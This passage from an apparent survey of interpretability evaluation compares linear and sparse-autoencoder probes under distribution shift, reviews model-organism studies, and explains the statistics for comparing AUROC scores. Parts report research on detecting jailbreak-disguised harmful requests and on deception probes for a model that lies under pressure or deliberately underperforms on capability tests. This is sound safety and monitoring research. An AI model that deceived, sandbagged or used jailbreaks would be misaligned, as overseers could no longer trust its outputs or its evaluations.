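Most of the comparisons above test each method on texts that resemble its training texts, but a detector in use will also receive other kinds. A probe trained to detect dangerous requests in one collection of prompts may need to work in another language, or on requests disguised in new ways. Researchers call a systematic difference between the training data and the test data a distribution shift. A shift usually lowers every method's score, but it can lower some much more than others, so the best method on familiar data may not be the best elsewhere.

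### How a shift can reverse a ranking

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training texts and doesn't help even on new texts of the same kind. A spurious correlation helps on new texts of the same kind but not after the data distribution shifts. True signal helps in both cases. Validation data from the same source as the training data can expose noise, but can't separate spurious correlations from true signal because it contains the same correlations.

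For example, suppose harmful prompts raise one entry of the activation by two standard deviations. In the training data, harmful prompts also happen never to be questions, and this raises a second entry by three standard deviations. The noise in the two entries is independent. One probe makes the best use of both entries, giving them weights of 2 and 3, while another uses only the first. The formula for dense scores, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), then gives:

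| Test data | Probe using both entries | Probe using the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmless prompts are questions, as in training | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Questions are equally common in both classes | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Only harmful prompts are questions | 0.16 | 0.92 |

A researcher with ordinary validation data would choose the first probe, which is much worse on either kind of shifted data. A larger validation set would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice. More training labels wouldn't help either, because using the second entry is correct for the training data.

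Real datasets contain cues like this. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, only the harmless prompts included questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that scored about 0.99 on each of three tasks about the topic of a news article, and concluded that it was classifying the articles by length.

A researcher who expects a shift in the data can validate on a kind of data that is absent from the training set, such as prompts from another source or in another language. This is a better guide to how the methods will rank in use, but only if the validation shift affects them much as the real one will.

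### The harmful-intent experiment

In a March 2025 report, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE probes hold up better than linear probes under distribution shift. They expected SAE probes to do better because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn spurious correlations. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful user requests.

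They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also rewrote some prompts to keep the alarming text but make the request harmless, for example by asking how many words the text contains. The unfamiliar test data used different sources, jailbreaks and rewrites:

| | Training and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
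|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe with probes on SAE latents, using 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the first two sets and 0.999 on the third. Single SAE latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The paper's summary calls this performance distinctly worse, but its detailed results describe the gap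 as generally small once a probe has five or more latents. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the original activations. They weren't limited to a few latents, so sparsity in the probe can't explain the drop.

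| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss from reconstruction is 16 to 27 times larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A researcher with only familiar data would reasonably conclude that the reconstruction keeps almost all the information the probe uses.

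Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs don't find the concepts this task requires, while linear probes work very well and take little compute. Because of this and negative results from other groups, they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and data. They couldn't determine why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack the right concepts or represent them poorly. The dictionary may also represent spurious cues just as well as the true signal.

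In that last case, sparsity could even do harm. In the example above, a probe limited to one entry would choose the second entry, because it separates the training classes by three standard deviations instead of two. The probe's AUROC would be 0.98 on familiar data and 0.50 once questions were equally common in both classes. This fits Marks's view, discussed earlier, that sparse probes might not generalise much better even with a perfect SAE.

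The experiment is strong evidence that linear probes can still perform well under a demanding shift, but it covers few kinds of shift. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts contain only two new jailbreaks and two new harmless rewrites. Because the linear probe scored 0.999, the test also couldn't show whether any other method would be better.

### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested more kinds of shifts, using 300 shifted test texts for each of eight tasks. For three tasks about phrases such as "living room", they changed the language of the texts. For three tasks about historical figures, such as whether a person was a politician, they altered the names or used cartoon characters instead. For the last two, about grammar and logical entailment, they used existing datasets designed as more extreme versions of the originals. Plain logistic regression did better overall than the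 single SAE probe they tested.

The choice of dictionary may have put the SAE probe at a disadvantage. In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used the dictionaries with the most active latents, because those made the best probes. Here they used one averaging 114 active latents because descriptions of them were available, although they also had a dictionary of the same size averaging 193.

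They traced one of the failures to a latent whose description mentions living rooms and parlours. Its AUROC was 0.99 on the English test texts but only 0.64 after translation into French. When they translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The latent therefore detects certain English words more than the concept of a living room.

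The table shows this latent and seven others that the same probe could use, with AUROC on English validation texts and French test texts.

| What the latent's description mentions | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
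| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Travel and attractions | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The latent for technical terms is second in English and last in French, where it does worse than chance. The latent for laboratory equipment rises from sixth place to first, though its lead of 0.008 over the living-room latent is negligible with 300 texts. The latents' descriptions help a little in predicting which ones carry over. The language model that ranked them by relevance in the earlier experiment put technical terms seventh, but it put laboratory equipment last. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the description of the laboratory-equipment latent is inaccurate or that the French texts contain a spurious cue of their own.

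### In-distribution ceilings

A probe may score low after a shift because the activations don't carry the concept in the new texts, at least in a form the probe can use, or because they carry it along a direction the probe didn't learn. To find out which, researchers can train the same kind of probe on part of the new dataset and test it on the rest. This score is an in-distribution ceiling, an estimate of how well the probe could do if it were trained on the right kind of data.

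Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, computed such ceilings for probes that detect deception. Each training example presented a factual statement as the model's reply to a system prompt telling it to be either honest or deceptive. They trained the probes to identify which instruction the model had received from its activations, then tested them on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies by the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. In some datasets the model was under pressure to lie, and in one it deliberately underperformed on capability tests.

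| Probe | AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard "honest" and "deceptive" prompts | 0.689 on average |
| Best single prompt pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 on average |
| Best prompt pair for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on 80% of the test dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The ceilings in the last row show that a linear probe at layer 20 can separate the replies almost perfectly on nine of the datasets. For those datasets, the 0.721 can't be explained by a lack of information about deception at that layer, or by a linear probe being too simple to use it. A linear probe trained on simple facts still gets less than half of the way from chance to the ceiling.

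Every transfer result should therefore be reported with its ceiling. A probe that scores 0.72 could gain at most 0.03 from better training data if the ceiling were 0.75, but up to 0.27 if it were 0.99. Two methods can also have different ceilings on the same dataset, so a gap between their transfer scores may have nothing to do with how well they transfer.

A high ceiling shows that some linear probe can separate the classes in a dataset, but not that it does so by detecting deception. In a dataset where the model lies because of an instruction, the probe might detect the instruction. Training a text-only classifier on the same 80% of the data would help to test this. Estimating a ceiling also requires enough data, and the smallest of the ten datasets has only 54 examples, which leaves about 11 in the held-out fifth.

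Scores differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The standard probe scored 0.984 on a dataset in which the model tries to convince a user of something, but 0.374 on one in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. Its ranking on the second dataset was backwards, so labels from one distribution don't guarantee that a probe will rank examples in the right direction on another. A probe whose prompts concerned dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the second dataset.

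Natarajan and colleagues argue that users who know what type of deception to expect could achieve the gains shown in the third row. They tested this on synthetic datasets for 16 types of deception. The probe designed for a type beat the standard probe for 12 of the types and was among the best three for 8. Matching the probe to the threat therefore helped somewhat, but the test doesn't show that a user could reach 0.797 on the original datasets without their labels. Rankings weren't very stable even within a dataset. When they split each dataset in half, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other only 45% of the time, though chance would give about 6%.

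They also trained 2,000 probes to see which choices mattered most. The system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer accounted for 2.7% and the set of facts for 2.5%. In this case, researchers who compared probes only by layer or pooling rule would have missed the main reason that some transferred better than others.

### A favourable result for sparse autoencoders

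Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) argues that SAE probes can transfer better than other probes. Its authors had an interest in a favourable result because they work for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that deployed the SAE probes in its AI agents.

Goodfire compared methods for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages. The probes classified each token using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained every method on synthetic messages, but it ran the final test on real ones. It measured recall and F1 instead of AUROC because missing personal information was the main danger. On real messages, the SAE probes had much higher recall than the probes on raw activations. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes but still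 did worse.

Parts of the comparison are well matched for the tool claim. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, then used the best classifier for each input. It also searched extensively over settings for the attention probes. Unlike the SAE probes, the attention probes gave rare classes extra weight in training, which would normally raise recall on those classes.

The choice of classifiers is a weaker part of the comparison. Goodfire used a random forest for the SAE latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both methods usually split on one entry at a time, which suits latents better than raw activations. Linear probes were the strongest baselines in the two studies above, yet the article gives no score for logistic regression on the raw activations of real messages. Even if XGBoost beat logistic regression on synthetic data, it could still have transferred worse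 to real messages.

The strongest competitor was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned to find personal information in the text without using Llama's activations. It matched the SAE probe's recall when a detection had to have exactly the right boundaries, and beat it when covering half of an item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are easier to extend because a company can add one for a new category without retraining the others.

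The SAE was also trained on unlabelled English and Japanese web text, so its advantage might come from the extra data. On English-only data from the training distribution, the SAE probes didn't beat the activation probes. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the shift was larger, much of the text was Japanese, the labels applied to single tokens, or the dictionary was smaller, but it leaves deciding between these explanations to future work. The result is reasonable evidence that an SAE probe can be the best of several probes under a realistic shift, but it doesn't show that latents generally transfer better than raw activations.

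### Concepts as a sample

An average over concepts describes only the concepts in the benchmark. To draw a conclusion about other concepts, researchers have to treat those in the benchmark as a sample, which is effectively smaller than the number of concepts when many of them are similar. Of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, 21 concern a particular two-word phrase, such as "credit card" or "human rights". A method that does well on one of these will probably do well on most of the others, so they provide much less evidence than 21 unrelated tasks would. Reporting an average for each kind of task would show whether one large group determines the overall ranking.

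Concepts in real text also tend to occur together, and a method may confuse them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this with sentences generated from a grammar and labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied how strongly two properties were correlated in the training data, for example by adding more sentences that were both positive and about science. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree in 75% of sentences, and 0.9 means 95%.

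One study compared linear probes with several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each method's score was the correlation between a concept's labels and the method's best-matching output, averaged over concepts. Probes scored highest, usually by a wide margin, when the correlation between concepts was 0.9 or lower, but their scores began to fall once it passed 0.5. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, kept a steady score even when two concepts always occurred together. In that case, a probe can't learn from the labels which of the two concepts to detect.

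The best method can therefore depend on how strongly concepts are correlated in the training data, which few papers measure. Mueller and colleagues still recommend supervised methods when the user knows which concept to look for, and their results support this unless the correlation is nearly complete. But they tested only four concepts, in sentences much simpler than real text.

### Test models as a sample

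The evidence about distribution shift comes from very few models. The harmful-intent and deception experiments both used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of the base version. They didn't repeat the test on shifted data with Llama-3.1-8B, which Goodfire used when it got a more favourable result, so the results could differ because of the model, the dictionary or the task.

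The choice of model matters even more when researchers test whether a method can uncover hidden behaviour. They usually use model organisms, which are models trained to have an unusual behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them from two language models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

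The researchers trained each behaviour into the models in seven ways. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that described the behaviour, and some from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one version, the researchers mixed the preference pairs into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points. They also made 96 distilled models by training a different base model on answers from a model that already had the behaviour.

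The table shows how often a language model that didn't know the behaviour could identify it from an activation oracle's answers.

| How the test model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with preference pairs in the original training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
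| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

A researcher could therefore report that activation oracles usually fail or that they often succeed, depending only on how the test models were made. The frequency of the behaviour can't explain most of the difference, because the researchers had matched it. Randomness in training probably doesn't explain it either, since changing the order of the training data had little effect. However, they tested this for only one behaviour.

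No simple rule predicted which models' hidden behaviour would be hard to find. The ranking of training methods by difficulty often changed with the behaviour, the base model or the interpretability method. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding unrelated text to the training data clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times, although many researchers expect such text to make hidden behaviour harder to find.

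These results don't directly rank interpretability methods, because Szablewski and colleagues also tested steering and two methods that translate activations into words, but scored them on different scales. The methods sometimes disagreed about which test models were hardest, so a ranking based on one test model could change with another. The same limitation applies to the earlier results for activation oracles on models that keep a secret, which could be much lower for models that acquired their secrets in another way.

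Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in several ways, including distillation, and matching the models on how often they show the behaviour. They studied small models with harmless behaviours, so the size of these effects in larger models with dangerous behaviours is still unknown.

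## How large a difference must be to count

Methods often differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC. Rerunning an experiment with other texts, random seeds or concepts would change every score a little, so a small lead may be luck. Papers often report error bars, but most error bars cover only part of this variation.

### Four sources of noise

Suppose a linear probe beats an SAE latent by 0.02. The test set could have contained other texts, on which the latent did better. Other training texts would have given the probe a different direction. Another random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights and the order of the data, could have changed either method. The benchmark could also have included other concepts. The usual error bars cover these sources as follows:

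| Error bar | Test texts | Training texts | Random seeds | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error from one test set | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spread over random seeds | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spread over cross-validation folds | Yes | Partly, because the folds overlap | Only if the seed changes too | No |
| Standard error over concepts | Yes, except for shared texts | Yes, except for shared texts | Yes, if each concept has its own seed | Yes |

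A spread over seeds can be especially misleading, because it may be tiny while other sources of variation are large. In the seizure-detection study discussed earlier, Johny and Sankoorikal estimated the benefit of adapting CBraMod from five seeds and got a 95% interval of −0.0002 to 0.0004 AUROC. The interval is narrow because all five seeds used the same two test patients. On those two patients, a BIOT network with random weights beat the pretrained one by 0.358. When Johny and Sankoorikal rotated through five groups of patients instead, the difference was −0.028 in one version of the test and 0.002 in another, which extra seeds on the original two patients would not have revealed.

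### The standard error of AUROC

A test set with 36 positives and 36 negatives has 1,296 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. One unusual negative affects 36 of them at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that accounts for this:

SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (n⁺ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n⁻ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n⁺n⁻) )

Here θ is the AUROC, Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Researchers can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores, or approximate them from the AUROC alone:

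Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)

Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

Hanley and McNeil's example uses a radiologist's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal. The AUROC is 0.893. Its standard error is 0.032 when Q₁ and Q₂ are estimated from the ratings and 0.033 with the approximation.

For a concept in AxBench, θ might be 0.94, with about 36 texts in each class. Then θ² = 0.8836, Q₁ = 0.8868 and Q₂ = 0.9109, so

SE = √( [0.0564 + 35 × 0.0032 + 35 × 0.0273] / 1,296 ) ≈ 0.029

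If the 1,296 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.007. They aren't, and the actual 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.88 to almost 1.00. An experiment of this size on a single concept therefore can't distinguish most of the methods in AxBench. *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) recommends an interval no wider than 0.1, which would require 48 texts per class here. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many texts.

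Averaging over concepts reduces the noise. If the errors on 500 concepts were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.029/√500, or about 0.0013. Then even a gap of 0.005 between two methods would be unlikely to come from the choice of test texts.

In AxBench, however, the errors are not independent. Wu and colleagues reused the ordinary negatives across concepts to save the cost of generating new ones. Suppose one of these negatives is a long, repetitive text to which many detectors give a high score. It lowers the AUROC of hundreds of concepts together, and averaging doesn't remove the error. If the errors on any two of K concepts have correlation ρ, and each has standard error σ, then

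SE of the mean = σ × √( (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K )

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the mean over 500 concepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 | 0.0067 |

The correlation is probably small, because each concept has its own positives and hard negatives, and different detectors don't all make mistakes on the same texts. Even so, a correlation of 0.05 would make the standard error five times as large. Adding more concepts with the same negatives could not bring it below σ√ρ, or 0.0066 in this case.

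### Two methods on the same texts

Two methods usually share their test texts, and a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Much of the noise then cancels when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. With equal standard errors σ and a correlation r between the two estimates,

SE of the difference = σ × √(2(1 − r))

For σ = 0.029, the standard error of the difference is 0.042 if the two estimates are unrelated and 0.019 if their correlation r is 0.8. Two methods' separate error bars can therefore overlap even when the difference between the methods is significant. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) provided a table for estimating r from the correlations between the two sets of ratings, assuming normally distributed scores.

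The standard test comes from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It computes the share of negatives that score below each positive, and the share of positives that score above each negative. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. In the earlier example, with positives at 9, 7 and 4 and negatives at 8, 3 and 1, the positives' shares are 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and the negatives' are 1/3, 1 and 1. Both sets average 7/9.

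To compare methods A and B, subtract each text's share under B from its share under A and call the result d. Then

SE² = (variance of d over the positives) / n⁺ + (variance of d over the negatives) / n⁻

z = (AUROC of A − AUROC of B) / SE

If the methods are equally good, z falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. The test uses the pairing through d, which is zero for a text that is equally hard for both methods. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that the variance estimate can be biased upwards or downwards when the test set is small.

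A paired bootstrap can also give a confidence interval for the difference between two methods when the measure has no convenient formula, such as recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The researcher draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, scores both methods on it, and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences over many draws is the confidence interval. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's test for AUROC alongside a bootstrap in which every method gets the same redrawn examples. Drawing separately for each method would lose the benefit of pairing. When many texts are versions of one item, the researcher should redraw whole items, since the versions aren't independent.

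DeLong's test and this bootstrap both treat the detectors as fixed. They can show that one trained probe beats one latent on texts like those in the test set, but not that a probe trained the same way on different texts would also win.

### Tests across concepts and folds

To draw a conclusion about concepts in general, researchers can subtract the two methods' AUROCs for each concept and run a paired t-test on the differences:

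t = mean difference / (s / √K)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences over K concepts. Wu and colleagues used a paired t-test when they found no significant difference among AxBench's top three methods. With 500 concepts and s = 0.05, a mean difference has to exceed about 0.0044 to be significant at the 5% level. The differences include noise from each concept's own training and test texts, so the test covers those sources too. It still assumes that the concepts are independent, and shared negatives or twenty near-identical tasks violate that assumption.

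*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) instead runs DeLong's test on each dataset and combines the results by Stouffer's method, which adds the z-scores and divides by √K. Dividing by √K assumes the tests are independent, and the paper acknowledges that its p-values aren't. Twenty tests with z = 0.5 each combine to z = 2.2, which looks significant, but if the tests have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the correct value is 1.3. Even with independent tests, the combined result only accounts for sampling noise in the test texts, so it applies to the datasets studied and not to new ones.

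Cross-validation causes a similar problem. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their texts, so the five results vary less than they would with five fresh training sets. In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction to the variance of the average over J splits:

variance = s² × (1/J + n_test / n_train)

The usual formula has only the 1/J term. With five folds, the correction raises the bracket from 0.20 to 0.45, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. If a method leads by 0.00, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02 on the five folds, its average lead is 0.022. The uncorrected 95% interval, 0.004 to 0.040, excludes zero, but the corrected one, −0.006 to 0.050, does not. After Johny and Sankoorikal applied the correction to their five patient groups, no positive effect of adaptation had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

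### Many comparisons, and what a tie means

AxBench's 12 methods form 66 pairs. If all 12 were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about three pairs would appear to differ by chance. If the researcher compared two equally good methods separately on each of 500 concepts at the same level, they would appear to differ on about 25. These false differences would occur even if each method had only one configuration, so they are separate from the luck involved in choosing among configurations.

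The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 66 pairs, z then has to exceed 3.4 instead of 1.96. A researcher can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods are equal. Suppose one experiment finds a lead of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.019, and another finds a lead of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.002. Neither lead is significant, but the first has a 95% interval of −0.027 to 0.047, so one method could be much better. The second experiment rules out any difference above about 0.005.

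Small experiments are especially likely to end in such a tie. Grolleau and colleagues recommend an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With 36 texts per class and r = 0.8, that is 0.052. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 1,000 texts per class, or about 2,500 if r were 0.5. As Grolleau and colleagues point out, the expected difference alone is therefore not enough to plan a test set. Their tool draws many larger samples from a small pilot set scored by both methods, runs DeLong's test on each sample, and reports how often the result is significant.

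A claim of equality requires an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, and calls the methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. Johny and Sankoorikal set the margin at 0.03 AUROC. Of their 18 comparisons with tuned probes, 12 passed, and they called the other six unresolved, not equal. They note that fewer would pass with a smaller margin. A margin of 0.03 would be too wide for AxBench, where difference-in-means and a bag of words differ by no more than that.

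### The audit of SAEBench

Researchers who propose a new SAE design often support it with small gains on SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether such gains mean anything. The audit, from May 2026, covers six tests:

- Sparse probing measures the accuracy of SAE probes limited to a few latents, using five datasets.
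- Sae-probes is a later addition that does the same with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.
- Autointerp measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from another model's description of it.
- RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject and leave others alone.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then switches off the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.
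- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on data where two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted property, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE was a public one with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If a score has standard deviation s over the five runs, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

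2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. The number after each test's name is how many latents it uses or switches off.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
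| Sae-probes, 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

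A gain of 0.02 could therefore easily be noise on sparse probing with one latent, but not on sae-probes. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s and averaging five lowers it to 1.5s, although the paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s. The thresholds also apply only to this SAE. Across the four SAEs Chanin tested, the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents ranged from 0.007 to 0.060, although that of sparse probing with five latents was always 0.003 or 0.004.

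These thresholds cover the randomness of the test but not of SAE training. For that, Chanin trained four close variants of one design, Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one also have to reconstruct the activation. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. He trained each variant with three seeds and scored it at nine checkpoints, then divided the variation in each score into three parts:

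| Score | Share from the variant | Share from the training seed | Share from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Sae-probes, 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Sae-probes, 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| TPP, 100 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four of those measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use, which the six tests are not meant to measure. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For nine scores, including sparse probing with one latent, each training seed produced a different best variant. Chanin notes that winners picked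 at random would all differ 38% of the time, so this result is an illustration of the problem rather than proof.

The count of seven is less certain because the simulation treated all 108 values of a score as independent, although each training run supplied nine of them. An analysis of variance on the averages of the 12 runs, calculated from the rounded shares, still separates the variants on both sae-probes scores, but gives a p-value of about 0.1 for RAVEL. A few scores that missed the 0.20 level, including TPP with 500 latents, do better in this analysis. The best variant also differs among the scores that pass. The variant with one nested size does best on reconstruction error, and the one with two does best on sae-probes with five latents.

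Chanin's last check used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He trained 35 SAEs on its synthetic activations and compared how each score ranked them with how they ranked by the match between their dictionaries and the true features. He measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Score | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
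| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept |
| TPP, 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 | −0.64 |

TPP and SCR failed more than one of the three checks, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. With 50 or more latents, TPP fell during training for every SAE he tested, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had almost no relation to true quality. With many latents switched off, SCR ranked SAEs in roughly the reverse of their true order. Even at its standard setting, it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one built from the true features. TPP with 500 latents shows why low noise isn't enough. It ranked the four Matryoshka variants almost identically across all three seeds, but its scores still fell during training.

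Without TPP and SCR, only RAVEL is left to test whether changing a latent has the right effect. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that its latents pointed in the wrong directions, the scores on TPP, SCR and RAVEL all collapsed, as they should. The scores on the probing tests and autointerp did not change, because those tests only use the encoder. Losing TPP and SCR matters little to someone who only wants to detect concepts.

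Sae-probes is steadier than sparse probing for two likely reasons. First, it averages over 113 datasets instead of five, which should reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √(113/5), or almost five, if each dataset adds independent noise. Second, it chooses the penalty on the classifier's weights for each dataset by cross-validation. A fixed penalty will be too weak for some datasets, so the classifier there changes more with the particular training texts. With one latent, the standard deviation was 0.009 for sparse probing and 0.001 for sae-probes, but with five latents the difference was smaller, 0.003 against 0.002. Because the two tests differ in both respects, this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

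Chanin is one of SAEBench's 15 authors, so he is criticizing a project he worked on. His check of training used only Gemma-2-2B, and his check of true quality used mainly one synthetic model, so the results could differ on other models. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.90 on one variation of the synthetic model and −0.10 on another.

### Mean, win rate and average rank

Even without noise, the winner can depend on how a paper summarises its results. The table shows the scores of three invented methods on six concepts. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scores highest.

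| Method | AUROC on concepts 1–3 | Concept 4 | Concepts 5–6 | Mean AUROC | Win rate | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.900** | 33% | 2.17 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.848 | **50%** | 2.00 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.880 | 17% | **1.83** |

A has the best mean because it never does badly. B wins most often, but sometimes by only 0.01, and it loses by much more. C has the best average rank because it is always first or second. Only the mean reflects how large the differences are, so it is the natural choice for someone who will use one method on many concepts, but the mean can depend heavily on a few concepts where a method fails.

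Another weakness of average rank is that it depends on which other methods are in the table. A and B each beat the other on three concepts, so without C they would tie. Adding C puts B ahead of A, although neither method's scores have changed.

In AxBench, difference-in-means has the highest mean AUROC over the four combinations of model and layer, at 0.942 against 0.938 for ReFT-r1. But ReFT-r1 ranks first in three of the four, and its average rank among the 12 methods is 2.25, compared with 2.63 for difference-in-means. ReFT-r1's mean is lower only because of layer 31 of the larger model, where it scores 0.869 and ranks sixth.

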